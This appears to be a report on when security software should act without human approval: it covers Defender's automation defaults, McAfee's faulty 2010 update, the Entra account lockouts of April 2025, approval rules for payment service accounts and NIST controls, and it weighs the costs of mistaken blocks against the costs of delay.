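Customers who choose automatic removal still have two safeguards. The software can only "soft delete" messages, so administrators can restore them for as long as the mailbox's retention settings allow. It also needs approval to remove clusters of more than 10,000 messages. But a company emailing a link to a benefits form to all 4,000 of its employees would be well under that limit. If the software wrongly judged the link malicious, it could remove every copy before anyone reviewed the case.

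Microsoft has also extended the automatic purge. Microsoft (2025) planned to turn on the purge of malicious Teams chat messages by default on January 6, 2026, for customers of a cheaper Defender plan, unless they opted out. Microsoft (2026) announced that the email purge would cover users' Deleted Items folders too, starting in June 2026. A mistake there would usually do little harm, because the user has already deleted the message.

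Microsoft doesn't give the share of customers that have turned on automatic removal of clusters. The nearest figure is from the SANS survey, in which 52% of organizations had automated phishing response, more than any other process. Phishing response can include analyzing a reported message, replying to the employee who reported it and deleting other copies, so a team could automate most of it and still approve each deletion.

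### Provoking a defender into blocking itself

An attacker who knows that an organization blocks traffic automatically can try to make it block traffic it needs. The simplest method is to forge the sender's address. If an attacker sends malicious-looking packets that appear to come from the organization's payroll provider, a carelessly written rule will block the provider. The attacker can cause this outage without breaking into anything.

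Forging an address is easiest with traffic that doesn't need a reply. A normal web connection begins with an exchange of messages, and replies to a forged address go to its real owner, so the attacker usually can't complete the connection. A rule that waits for a completed connection before blocking an address is therefore much harder to trigger with a forged one. But an attacker could avoid forgery by renting space on the same cloud address as an important service and attacking from there.

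A false indicator in a shared feed could also make many organizations block the same legitimate service at once. The potential damage grows with the number of governments that block automatically from that feed. IACD uses the term "autoimmunity" for recognizing and responding to submissions that would harm a feed's recipients.

The low-regret test removes much of the incentive for this. An attacker gains little by tricking a state into blocking a domain that nobody there uses, and under the test an analyst reviews blocks on most services worth disrupting. An attacker could still exploit the gaps described earlier, such as an essential service that has just moved to a new domain.

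Protected lists close some of those gaps. Each organization has its own list, and Frick recommends that sharing centers also list services that are critical to their members, even if they are little known elsewhere. One example is a payroll company that serves 30 counties. An attacker who breaks into that company also benefits from its protection, so Frick has software send an alert about a listed service to an analyst instead of discarding it.

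Expiring blocks limit how long a mistake lasts. Suppose a wrongful block costs a county $2,000 a day and nobody realizes the block is the cause. It would cost $14,000 if it expired after seven days, compared with $60,000 after 30 days. A short limit gives up little protection if attackers have already moved to new addresses. Watson also suggests letting an organization's own blocks lapse once security vendors have taken over the blocking.

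A mistaken block on a busy legitimate service might never expire, because the service could appear in alerts every week and the software could keep renewing the block. In the pilot, if an indicator reappeared more than seven days after its last scoring, the software either reassessed it or sent it out again with a new expiry date. It didn't reassess indicators that analysts had already vetted or validated. The laboratory's methodology includes a separate procedure for revoking a wrong score, but somebody has to notice the error first. Frick also recommends designing each block so that staff can easily undo it.

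Limiting how much software can block without approval reduces the damage a faulty rule can do. A team might let software block 200 addresses an hour and require approval for more, much as Microsoft requires approval for very large clusters of mail. An attacker could use up the allowance with 200 worthless addresses and then attack from another. The team can make this harder by having the software alert an analyst as soon as blocking becomes unusually frequent and by keeping a separate allowance for its most reliable rules.

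## Quarantining files and isolating computers: McAfee in 2010 and Microsoft Defender today

Security software can quarantine a suspicious file or isolate the whole computer from the network. Antivirus programs have quarantined files without human review for decades, while many teams still want a person to approve each isolation. This seems sensible in most cases, because losing the network stops most of a person's work, while losing a file usually stops only one program. But quarantining a file that the computer needs to run can be more disruptive than isolating the computer, as McAfee's customers found on April 21, 2010.

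### McAfee's faulty update

McAfee, a large antivirus company, regularly sent customers new lists of patterns for its software to treat as malicious. It released list 5958 at 6 a.m. Pacific time, according to a company statement in Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs*. One pattern, meant to detect the W32/Wecorl.a virus, also matched svchost.exe, a genuine Windows file. Krebs on Security (2010) noted that many legitimate programs use svchost.exe and that malware often injects itself into the file, so an infection there would have been believable.

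The failure affected computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. The antivirus software downloaded the new list, matched the genuine file and quarantined it, all without needing anyone's approval. Microsoft (2010) warned that the computer would then restart repeatedly and might crash to a blue error screen.

Many companies managed their antivirus software centrally with McAfee's ePolicy Orchestrator. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* reports that this product seems to have spread the faulty list faster and could not undo the damage, because the affected computers lost their network connection. Quarantining one file had therefore also isolated the computer, and this was worse than deliberate isolation because staff could not reverse it remotely.

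McAfee removed the faulty list from its download servers for corporate customers and issued a small file, EXTRA.DAT, that suppressed the false detection. Staff could then restore svchost.exe from quarantine, according to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*. McAfee also released a repair tool that did both. According to the company's instructions, reproduced in ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix*, the tool first suppressed the detection and then looked for a spare copy of the file in Windows' backup folders. If the file had been restored first, the computer could have quarantined it again. For the same reason, US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) told users to install list 5959 or later before running a scan. Somebody presumably had to carry the tool to any computer that had no network connection.

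Early estimates of the number of affected computers started at 30,000, according to Tom's Hardware. McAfee's statement described "moderate to significant performance issues", which understated the problem, since affected computers wouldn't stay on. *McAfee Apologizes for Killing Windows* (Courbanou, 2010) reports that the company soon apologized. McAfee fixed that detection by withdrawing the list and issuing a new one, but preventing similar failures would have required changes to how it tested and released its lists. Testing the list on a few ordinary Windows XP computers would probably have exposed the error.

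Microsoft made a smaller mistake of this type in January 2023, when a faulty update caused Defender to delete program shortcuts from the Start menus and taskbars of many Windows computers. The programs still worked, but people couldn't find them in the usual places.

### One error on thousands of computers

McAfee's error would have been a nuisance on one computer, but it affected thousands on the same morning. The added harm depends on how fast staff can repair them.

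Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, and its antivirus software wrongly disables one a day on average. If the mistakes are unrelated, the help desk repairs about one computer a day. Over 10,000 days, the company loses at most 10,000 days of computer use.

Now suppose that the mistakes all come from one bad update, which disables every computer once in those 10,000 days. The average is still one a day. But if the help desk can repair 500 computers a day, the last employee waits 20 days and the average employee waits about ten, so the company loses 100,000 days of use. In general, if N computers fail together and staff repair k a day, the loss is about

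N²/(2k).

Doubling the speed of repair halves the loss, but halving the number of affected computers cuts it to a quarter, so limiting how far a mistake can spread is more useful than repairing computers faster. If the company had installed the update on 100 computers and waited an hour before continuing, it would have lost about ten days of use. The other 9,900 computers would have gone an extra hour without the new protection, which adds little risk on most days but a lot during a fast-moving outbreak.

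Human review works better here if it begins when the number of alerts is unusual than if every quarantined file needs approval. An analyst who saw a single alert about svchost.exe, labeled with the name of a real virus, could easily have approved the quarantine, but 500 alerts about the same Windows file in ten minutes would have led the analyst to suspect McAfee's update.

Vendors are still working on this problem. In November 2026, Microsoft announced new customer controls over how security changes roll out, so that teams can install urgent protection quickly without avoidably disrupting essential systems (*Ignite 2026*, 2026).

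### What Defender's automation levels hold back

Microsoft Defender has for years been able to act on files automatically, with an optional approval step. An alert can trigger an automated investigation of the computer. Microsoft says these investigations follow processes that security analysts use. Defender gives each piece of evidence a verdict of "malicious", "suspicious" or "no threats found", and can then quarantine a file, stop a service or remove a scheduled task.

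A Microsoft Defender customer can divide its computers into device groups and choose a level of automation for each. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes five levels.

| Level | What runs without approval | What waits for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All actions against items with a malicious verdict | Nothing |
| Semi, core folders | Actions on files outside the operating system's folders | Actions on files inside them |
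| Semi, non-temporary folders | Actions on files in temporary folders | Actions on files anywhere else |
| Semi, all folders | No actions on files | Actions on all files |
| No automated response | Nothing, because no investigation runs | Nothing |

The two middle settings use a file's location to judge roughly how risky it is to quarantine. A program that recently arrived in a temporary folder is rarely essential, while a file in the Windows folder may be one the computer needs, such as svchost.exe. But a factory's control software might sit in an ordinary folder, and quarantining it could stop production even though the computer still worked.

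These levels also apply only to automated investigations. Even with no automated response, other protection features may act, depending on how the customer has configured its antivirus software. A customer that requires approval for core folders therefore can't assume that antivirus software with a faulty update would need that approval before acting on files there.

If a Defender investigation finds the same suspect item on other computers, it normally expands to include them, but expanding to ten or more requires approval. This limit could catch a repeated error early. It may help less if every computer raises its own alert, because Defender adds those alerts to the investigation as they arrive.

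If nobody answers a request for approval within seven days, Defender treats the request as rejected and leaves the file where it is.

### How the default changed

Microsoft's automated investigations originally required approval for every action by default. Microsoft changed the default to full automation for customers who joined on or after August 16, 2020, and had not defined any device groups. In a blog post, the company explained that it had improved its detection accuracy and added a way to undo actions (israelcohen, 2021, *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*). Starting on February 16, 2021, it also switched existing customers who had signed up for preview features, but it did not change device groups whose automation level a customer had set.

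In support of full automation, Microsoft reports that customers who use it had 40% more "high-confidence malware samples" removed than customers at lower levels of automation. Some of that difference is almost inevitable, because malware that needs approval for removal stays in place if nobody approves the request. The figure also counts only correct removals, so readers can't tell from it whether full automation removed more harmless files. Customers who choose full automation may also differ in other ways, such as having more computers or more malware.

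The 40% figure also dates from about 2020. The January 2021 post described it as a finding from "the past year", but it can look more recent because Microsoft's documentation still used nearly the same words in 2024. Defender's accuracy and the attacks have probably both changed since 2020.

Microsoft was more sympathetic to caution in an earlier post. It ranked full automation as "best" and requiring approval for core folders as "better", but acknowledged that not everyone was ready for full automation.

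In September 2026, Microsoft stopped running these investigations as a separate feature on computers. Microsoft's *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026) says detection and response now happen automatically as part of the antivirus protection, which it describes as lifting "the onus of protection from customers". The notice covers scripts that start an investigation, but not what happens to the approval levels. Everywan's *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026), from a company that sells managed security, found all five levels still in the documentation the day before the change. If the investigations no longer produce approval requests, a customer could keep a setting that requires approval but never receive a request.

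### Acting on an attack instead of a file

In 2023, Microsoft introduced a different type of automation called automatic attack disruption. It looks for an attack in progress by combining evidence from computers, accounts, email and online applications into one incident. It then identifies the computers and accounts the attacker is using and contains them.

*Defender XDR Automatic Attack Disruption* (Partyka, 2024) gives an example that combines evidence from three Microsoft products. An employee clicks a link in an email, their computer connects to an internet address, and someone signs in to their account from that same address. Each event is common, but together they suggest that the link led to a fake sign-in page, which captured the employee's details and passed them to the real service.

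A short calculation shows why the combination is so much stronger. The odds of an attack are the chance that it is real divided by the chance that it isn't. For each signal, let L be how many times more common it is in attacks than in harmless activity. If the signals are independent, then

odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃.

Suppose one case in 10,000 is an attack, and each signal is 100 times as common in attacks as in harmless cases. One signal raises the chance of an attack to about 1%, two raise it to 50%, and three raise it to 99%. The three signals together would justify containing the account, even though a product that saw only one of them would not have good grounds to do so.

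The multiplication gives the wrong answer when signals share an innocent cause. For example, many companies route employees' traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), so an employee's computer connects to the VPN's address and the employee's sign-in comes from that same address. The third signal then adds almost nothing to the second, and the chance of an attack stays near 50%. Software that treated all three signals as independent would still calculate 99%.

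In the QNET case, Defender isolated a computer 128 seconds after the first alert. Microsoft says two independent detection engines fired within the same second. One flagged a suspicious command, and the other recognized a pattern consistent with an attack. Both were right, but they were reacting to activity on the same computer, so their signals probably overlapped more than signals from separate products would.

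### What the 99% means

Microsoft says it keeps the confidence of containment actions at 99% or higher, based on production data, meaning that at least 99% of its detectors' detections are real attacks. It first runs each detector in an audit mode, which records what the detector would have done without containing anything. Microsoft then gradually releases only the detectors that meet the standard to customers. Audit testing and gradual release could have helped McAfee's customers in 2010.

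A precision of 99% would justify taking many actions without human review. Under the earlier rule, acting at once would be better unless a mistake would do more than 99 times as much harm as the delay. Isolating either the laptop or the payment server from the earlier examples would easily meet that test.

But average precision can be high even when precision is poor on a few important machines. Suppose 99 of every 100 actions affect workstations and 99.4% of those are right, while the other affects a server, where only 60% are right. Overall precision is still 99%. If wrongly isolating a particular server would cost $5 million and waiting would cost $1 million, the threshold for that server is 5/6, or about 83%. Isolating it would appear justified based on the published average, even though the 60% precision for servers is below the threshold.

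Microsoft decides which detections were right by combining the outputs of machine-learning models, correlations between its products and expert classification of incidents. If the correlation that triggered an action also helps to classify it as correct, some mistakes could be counted as successes. The VPN error above could have been counted this way if neither an expert nor the customer noticed it. Expert review reduces this problem, but Microsoft hasn't published how many cases its experts check or how often customers report a mistake that it had counted as a success.

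Figures for volume are less precise. Cyber Security News repeats Microsoft's figures of about 35,000 incidents disrupted each month and an average of three minutes to stop a ransomware attack. If each incident led to one action and 99% were right, about 350 actions a month would be wrong. That is a small number across all of Microsoft's customers, but an error affecting a hospital's sign-in server would be serious. The page also reports a "300% decrease" in the likelihood of successful encryption attacks, which is impossible because a likelihood can't fall by more than 100%. Microsoft may have meant that it fell to a third.

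The speed figures depend on when timing starts. At QNET, Defender finished isolating the computer 128 seconds after the first alert, taking 102 seconds to decide on isolation, 14 to start it and 12 to complete it. But the user had opened the malicious file at some point between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker's code may have been on the computer for most of an hour before that alert. Microsoft reports seeing no further malicious activity after the isolation.

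Precision also leaves out the attacks the software doesn't disrupt. A detector that acts only in the clearest 1% of attacks could be 99% precise and still leave nearly all attacks to analysts. Microsoft hasn't disclosed what share of attacks it disrupts or how long wrongly contained computers stay cut off.

### Containing, isolating and releasing a computer

Defender has several ways to cut off an attacker, and they affect the user differently.

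| Action | How it works | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a device | Other computers running Defender refuse to communicate with it | Its connections to the internet and to machines without Defender |
| Isolate a device | The device itself blocks most traffic | Its connection to Defender, and any services the customer has exempted |
| Contain a user | Protected computers refuse the account's sign-ins, file access and network connections | The account's access to services elsewhere |

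Defender can also disable the account itself. Containing a device works even if that computer doesn't run Defender, because the computers around it do the blocking. But an attacker who is controlling the computer from the internet may keep that control. Trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026) explains that isolation prevents this by blocking traffic on the compromised computer. Microsoft added automatic isolation as a preview feature in May 2026.

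Microsoft has limited the new automatic isolation to workstations. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that isolation ends by itself after a set period, and that staff can end it sooner. The time limit reduces the disruption from a mistaken isolation, but if an attack begins on a Friday night and nobody investigates before the isolation ends, the attacker's program could reconnect.

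Defender uses narrower measures for servers. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* explains that fully isolating some servers would disrupt the whole organization. These include domain controllers, DNS servers (which translate names into network addresses) and DHCP servers (which assign addresses to computers). Defender instead blocks specific kinds of traffic according to the server's role. This is better than choosing between full isolation and nothing, because a domain controller could keep handling sign-ins while other computers refuse the connections that an attacker would use to spread ransomware from it.

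Staff can release a contained computer or re-enable an account from the incident page or from Defender's list of actions. Microsoft has also added a status column, in preview, that shows which restrictions are still in force and which have ended. This is useful in a large organization because a log of past actions doesn't show who is still locked out.

Sometimes another program undoes the action first. Microsoft warns that some companies run scripts to make sure every current employee has a working account. Such a script could re-enable an account that Defender has just disabled and restore the attacker's access.

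### Approval for the file but not for the computer

According to Appel's *Configure automatic attack disruption in Microsoft Defender XDR*, attack disruption is on by default for customers with the required licenses and products. Microsoft states that it can act without manual approval even at the "semi" approval levels described earlier, and that only "no automated response" exempts a group of devices.

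A customer could therefore require approval before Defender quarantines any file, but let it contain the whole computer without approval. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which software handles the small action and a person approves the large one. The larger action can still be justified because attack disruption relies on a combination of signals, while a verdict on one file may rest on little evidence. Attack disruption also acts during an attack, when waiting is harmful.

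But a security manager who selected "require approval for all folders" might reasonably believe that people approve everything Defender does. In a survey, that manager would probably mistakenly report that AI acts only with human approval.

Customers can exempt particular accounts, groups of devices and network addresses from automated responses. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this, because an attacker who takes over an exempt machine faces less resistance. Exempting a group of devices also turns off automated investigations for that group. A hospital that wants a person to approve any containment of its patient-record servers would therefore have to give up both automated responses and automated investigations on them.

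To turn attack disruption off completely, a customer has to open a support case and briefly explain why. The customer still receives the alerts afterward. Opting out therefore takes a little work, whereas accepting the feature takes none.

Customers of Alert Logic, which sells managed detection and response, create automated responses and can attach lists of things that those responses must not touch. Alert Logic's *Exclusions* suggests listing the public addresses of the customer's data centers, the entry points to its VPN and any outside scanners it has hired, so that the software doesn't block them. It also suggests listing the security team's computers. A customer who follows this process has to think at least once about what the automation might break. Sophos likewise has its customers choose a response mode when they join.

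### Whether keeping a default is a decision

Microsoft doesn't seem to have published how many customers keep its defaults, exempt their servers or turn attack disruption off. The 2021 blog post mentions companies "left with the default" of requiring approval. This suggests that many customers had never changed it, but the post gives no number. Everywan suspects that, for some older customers, Defender still proposes removals that expire after seven days because nobody looks at them.

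An untouched default can reasonably be treated as the organization's decision, because the organization bought the product, Microsoft documents the setting, and an administrator can change it. Some customers clearly know what they have accepted. Microsoft says QNET relies on attack disruption to handle the first five minutes of a serious incident so that its small team can look for the cause. That reliance amounts to standing authorization, even if QNET never changed the setting.

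The change in Defender's default shows the weakness of this argument. If one company joined in July 2020 and a similar one joined that September, and neither defined device groups or changed any settings, the first would require approval for every file and the second for none. Their settings would differ because of when they joined, so the difference would not indicate how much either company trusts automation.

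Microsoft could estimate how many customers chose full automation and how many just kept the default by comparing those who joined just before August 16, 2020, with those who joined just after. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 25% of the earlier group and 85% of the later group use full automation today. If the two groups are otherwise alike, about 25% of customers would choose full automation under either default, 15% would avoid it under either, and the other 60% would keep whichever default they were given. Microsoft would need to leave out the preview customers it switched in 2021.

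A default can also come to cover actions that didn't exist when the customer accepted it. In November 2026, Microsoft released a preview of vulnerability shielding, which protects systems with known flaws until staff can install a permanent fix. It is on by default, and during an attack it applies restrictions without human approval. A manager who carefully reviewed Defender's settings in 2023 and chose to keep them could not have considered this feature.

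Exemptions are better evidence of what an organization wants than a lack of exemptions. If a company leaves its 3,000 laptops under automatic containment but exempts the 12 servers that run its warehouse, somebody has compared the harm of a mistake with the harm of a delay. A company with no exemptions may have made the same comparison and accepted the risk everywhere, or it may never have reviewed the settings.

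Requiring approval before Defender removes any file does not guarantee human review. A company with this setting may have a careful security team that answers each request within minutes. Its requests may also have been expiring unread since 2020, in which case its computers get neither automatic removal nor human review.

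## Locking accounts automatically: the Microsoft Entra lockouts of April 2025

On Saturday, April 19, 2025, people at many organizations couldn't sign in to Microsoft 365. Entra, the Microsoft service that checks who is signing in, had wrongly reported that their passwords had leaked. Their employers' security policies automatically blocked them before anyone at the employer had looked at the report.

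Software can also respond to a suspicious account in milder ways. The main difference between them is how the owner gets back in.

### Five actions on an account

| Action | What stops | How the owner gets back in |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a second factor, such as a code from a phone | Nothing, if the owner has the phone | Enters the code |
| Ending a session | Open applications, once the access token expires | Signs in again |
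| Forcing a password reset | New sign-ins until the reset | Passes a second-factor check and chooses a new password |
| Disabling the account | Everything behind that sign-in | Waits for an administrator |
| Revoking a key used by software | Every program that uses the key | Staff install a new key in each program |

This order, from mildest to harshest, assumes that the owner has already registered a second factor, such as a phone. Microsoft's *Configure and enable risk policies* warns that if they haven't, a request for a second factor also locks them out until an administrator helps. The administrator can issue a temporary password but then has to get it to someone who can't read their email.

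The last row is different because software, rather than a person, signs in to a service account. For example, a program might use one to send orders from a shop's website to its warehouse. A program can't respond to a prompt on a phone, so asking it for a second factor has the same effect as blocking it.

### Why people accept lockouts after wrong passwords

For decades, computers have temporarily locked accounts after several wrong passwords, without asking an administrator. People accept this partly because there are so many attacks. Microsoft (2024) reported blocking about 4,000 password attacks a second in 2023. Collins (2026) describes a single password-spraying campaign that made 81 million login attempts on Microsoft 365 accounts.

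Even a short lockout makes guessing a password much harder. Suppose a program can try 100 passwords a second. With no lockout, it could try 8.6 million a day on one account. If every ten wrong guesses lock the account for 15 minutes, it could try only about 960 a day.

Mistaken lockouts also do little harm. They usually affect an employee who has forgotten a new password, knows what went wrong and can try again in 15 minutes. An attacker could lock out a whole company by entering wrong passwords for everyone, but each lock would still end by itself.

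Attackers can stay under the lockout limit by password spraying, or trying a few common passwords on each of many accounts. Lockouts also don't stop someone who already has the right password. Stopping that person requires judging who is signing in, which is harder to automate than counting wrong guesses.

### How a risk score blocks a sign-in

Entra's ID Protection feature rates two kinds of risk as low, medium or high. Sign-in risk is the chance that a particular sign-in didn't come from the account's owner, and signing in from an unfamiliar place can raise it. User risk is the chance that an attacker has compromised the account, based on everything detected so far, and a leaked password raises it.

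At each sign-in, Entra compares these ratings with rules that the customer has set. Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies* describes three responses to user risk:

- Block the user until someone deals with the risk.
- Require a password change.
- Require "risk remediation", in which Entra chooses between a password change and, for people who sign in without a password, ending their sessions and making them sign in again. Microsoft dropped the "preview" label from this option in June 2026, according to *Identity Protection Policies* (2026).

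The customer also chooses the risk rating that triggers the response. Acting only on high risk interrupts fewer people but lets more attackers through. Microsoft recommends risk remediation when user risk is high, and a second-factor check when sign-in risk is medium or high. Under either policy, the customer authorizes the response in advance for every case that meets the chosen rating.

Microsoft prefers letting users fix the problem themselves because blocking sometimes stops legitimate work. But CISA's *BOD 25-01* required US civilian federal agencies to block high-risk users by June 20, 2025, and under CISA's baseline the block lasts until an administrator fixes the account. Agency officials can make exceptions for operational reasons if they accept the risk. *USR*, a template from Australia's signals intelligence agency (ASD), also blocks high-risk users.

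The stricter policy makes sense if the attacker can pass the second-factor check. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who kept their access by using victims' multifactor authentication settings. An attacker who has added their own phone to an account could pass the check and choose the new password. Microsoft therefore advises administrators to block a compromised user if they suspect the attacker can do this.

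Microsoft doesn't seem to have published how many customers use these policies, or how many of them choose a block over a reset. Full use of ID Protection requires a premium license, so customers without one haven't necessarily chosen either. Entra also blocks some sign-ins by itself when they are rated risky with very high confidence.

### What went wrong in April 2025

Office 365 IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) reproduces a statement from Microsoft support about the cause of the lockouts. On Friday, April 18, Microsoft found that it had been storing some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in, in its internal logs. The logs should have held only information about the tokens. Microsoft corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens as a precaution. Invalidating them "inadvertently generated alerts" that the users' credentials may have been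 compromised. Microsoft said it had no indication that anyone had used the tokens without authorization.

According to the statement, the alerts occurred between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday, April 20. That date is probably a day late, because Office 365 IT Pros' log shows that its account's tokens were revoked at 05:01 UTC on Saturday. BleepingComputer's *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap* also places the alerts on Saturday morning.

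*Microsoft Entra Lockouts Spark Concern Over New Security Feature Rollout* (Apostol, 2025) reported that many administrators at first blamed a new app called MACE Credential Revocation. The app had appeared in their systems just before the alerts, and a Microsoft engineer reportedly told one customer that its rollout was the cause. Both explanations could be right if Microsoft used the app to invalidate the tokens. The log supports this because it shows the app changing the date from which the account's refresh tokens were valid.

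The figures for the scale of the lockouts come from two Reddit posts quoted in BleepingComputer's first report. An administrator at a company that manages other companies' IT wrote that about a third of its accounts were locked. A managed detection and response (MDR) provider reported more than 20,000 notifications overnight from different customers. Neither figure gives the total number of people locked out, and some of the notifications may not have led to a lockout. Microsoft said the logging error affected a "small percentage of users", and Office 365 IT Pros had only one account blocked.

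Administrators had good reasons to doubt the alerts. Affected accounts had unique passwords and second-factor protection, and showed no suspicious sign-ins. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* reports that even people who signed in without passwords lost access. One administrator quoted in TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* found nothing else that day that explained why the users' risk went "from zero to high".

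### Where a review could have stopped it

Invalidating the tokens alone would have been a small nuisance, because people could have signed in again. They were locked out because of the false reports that their passwords had leaked.

| Step | What happened | What a review could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Microsoft stored whole tokens for some users | Found the error sooner |
| Invalidation | Microsoft ended the affected sessions | Tried it on a few accounts and noticed the alerts |
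| Risk flag | Entra reported leaked credentials | Checked for a matching leaked password |
| Customer's policy | The policy blocked the user at sign-in | Noticed how many accounts had the same flag |

Microsoft had the best opportunity to stop the error. According to its current description, Entra reports a leaked credential only after confirming that it matches the user's current password. Entra always rates such a user as high-risk because the match proves that the password leaked. Invalidating tokens triggered the April alerts, so there was apparently no such match, but customers' policies still responded as if the passwords had leaked.

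Customers could hardly have found this fault by testing their policies. Microsoft and CISA both recommend starting a new policy in report-only mode to see who it would have blocked. This test can reveal a badly written rule, but not an error that Microsoft introduces months later.

Requiring someone at the customer to approve each lockout might not have helped much either. As with McAfee's faulty update, an analyst could easily have approved a single case, because only the number of cases would have looked suspicious. Entra applies the policy to each sign-in separately, so the analyst would have had to look at all the alerts together to notice the pattern.

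The choice between blocking accounts and requiring password resets probably mattered more. Suppose Entra wrongly flags 100 employees, who all try to sign in at once. If each can reset their own password in ten minutes, they lose about 17 hours of work in total. If one administrator has to clear the accounts one by one, at three minutes each, the last employee waits five hours and the total loss is about 250 hours.

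Microsoft provides a script that dismisses every alert at once, which would save the administrator time, but if one of the 100 passwords really had leaked, the script would dismiss that alert too. Petri recommends checking when each user's risk rating last changed and clearing only the accounts this incident affected. Office 365 IT Pros suspected a false positive but reset its password anyway, which restored access without assuming the alert was wrong.

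### A service account that supports payments

Unlike an employee, a payment program can't reset its own password. In Cybersecurity Dive, Tines describes an AI agent that detects suspicious activity in a service account used for payment processing and recommends disabling the account. The account may be compromised, but disabling it could stop customers from paying.

Ordinary risk policies may not cover this account. Microsoft recommends excluding service accounts from policies written for people and using separate policies for software identities. CISA urges agencies to adopt the separate policies but leaves them out of its baseline because they require an additional license.

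Tines argues that the security team and the payment service's owners must agree on the conditions for acting before software can disable the account by itself. They would need to know:

- **Which processes use the account.** Losing a background task may be tolerable overnight, while losing the checkout page may not be.
- **Who owns the payment service.** The security team also needs to know who decides if the owner is unavailable.
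- **How much disruption is acceptable.** Ten minutes without payments may cost little at 4 a.m. and a lot during a sale.
- **What evidence is enough.** The agreement has to cover cases where the evidence is incomplete.
- **How to restore the account.** Re-enabling it may take seconds, but payments that failed in the meantime may need to be run again.

Tines warns that "silence should not become accidental permission". Sophos's no-answer option does turn silence into permission, but the customer has chosen this in advance. A payment company could also let silence permit a mild action, while still requiring an answer before anyone disables the account.

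Several milder actions could contain the threat, depending on what the attacker is doing.

| Action | Effect on payments | What it might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Let the account sign in only from the payment servers | None, if the list of servers is complete | An attacker who controls one of those servers |
| Remove permissions that payments don't need | None, if the team chooses correctly | False payments |
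| Hold payments to new recipients | Only those payments wait | Theft of customer data |
| Install a new key, then revoke the old one | None, if the program can switch keys while running | An attacker who can read the new key too |

These alternatives also change the earlier calculation. That rule assumed that a reviewer who found a real attack would take the same action as the software, only later. Here the reviewer might stop the attacker without stopping payments. Disabling the account at once then costs C whether or not the attack is real, while waiting costs pD. Disabling it at once is better only when

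p > C/D.

With the payment server's invented costs of $200,000 for C and $300,000 for D, the threshold rises from 40% to about 67%.

Software could also restrict the account to the payment servers immediately and then ask a person what to do next. Let M be the cost of the restriction and h the share of D that it fails to prevent. The expected loss is

M + phD.

Suppose M is $5,000, h is 20% and p, the chance of a real attack, is 50%. Restricting the account has an expected loss of $35,000, compared with $150,000 for waiting and $200,000 for disabling it. Restricting has a lower expected loss than waiting whenever p is above about 2%, so automation could restrict an account without approval on much weaker evidence than it would need to disable one.

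But if the attacker controls a payment server, the restriction might prevent nothing. If h is 100% and an attack is certain, the restriction would cost $305,000, and disabling the account would be better. The agent therefore needs to find out where the suspicious activity is coming from and how likely it is to be an attack.

*Automated Response Playbook Criteria* addresses this case with a list of critical service accounts that software may disable only under specific override conditions. NHIMG, a group that publishes guidance on software identities, also recommends human approval before revoking keys used in live systems. Both rules protect payments from a mistaken shutdown, but they let a real attacker keep access unless the organization also authorizes a milder response.

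### The case for acting within minutes

At NCSA, the attacker was probing other machines two minutes after signing in. Disabling the account after the first alert would not have prevented that first burst, and might not have ended open connections. But cutting off the attacker's access then, instead of when an analyst arrived, could have prevented most of the three and a half hours of attacks that followed.

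Delay can also make an attacker harder to remove. KBY Technologies' *Device Code Phishing* reports that the security company Huntress found 468 devices that attackers had registered in Entra at 305 organizations in November 2026. A registered device lets the attacker back in even after the user changes the password. If software ends the session before the attacker registers a device, a password reset may be enough. Once a device is registered, staff also have to find and delete it.

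Microsoft's *Identity under attack* argues that identity threats are changing too fast for manual defenses to keep up. Microsoft sells automated defenses, but the two-minute gap at NCSA supports the argument for speed. That doesn't mean software should always take the harshest action. For most employees, ending the session and requiring a password reset is quick and does little harm if the alert is wrong.

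Execut
ives' accounts are a harder case. The sample playbook lets software disable ordinary accounts after several high-confidence alerts, but management or senior analysts must approve disabling the account of any executive on a "do not disable" list. Requiring approval avoids locking out a finance director during a negotiation, but it also gives an attacker more time to use an account that may be able to approve large payments. Software could immediately end the director's sessions and hold payments to new recipients, while a person phones the director before deciding whether to disable the account.

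## Where official guidance and proposed autonomy scales put the line

Government agencies have issued guidance on which security actions software should take alone, but they mostly leave the decision to each organization. Two research papers propose scales of autonomy and rules for choosing a level.

### NIST's controls for automated response

NIST's *SP 800-53* is a catalog of security measures, called controls. US federal agencies must use it, and many other organizations do so voluntarily. A companion document, *SP 800-53B*, lists the controls that low-, moderate- and high-impact systems need, where "impact" means the harm a security failure would do. Each organization decides whether it needs the controls that aren't on any of these lists. Five controls in the catalog are relevant to automated response.

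| Control | What it asks for | Required for |
|---|---|---|
| Automated incident handling | Software that supports the people handling an incident | Moderate and high impact |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | The ability to change firewall rules or isolate parts of a system within a set time | Optional |
| Automatic disabling of a system | The ability to switch a system off automatically after violations the organization has defined | Optional |
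| Automated response to suspicious events | Notifying named staff and taking the least disruptive action that ends the event | Apparently optional |
| Automated response to integrity violations | Shutting down, restarting or taking another chosen step after an unauthorized change to software or data | High impact |

The levels for the first three controls come from NIST Mapper's *IR-4*, an unofficial guide to the catalog, and the level for the last comes from STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*.

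NIST's examples of "automated incident handling" are incident management systems and tools for recording network traffic and collecting evidence, so an organization could meet this requirement without letting software contain attacks. Even an "automated response to suspicious events" can be just asking a person to respond, which NIST counts among the least disruptive actions.

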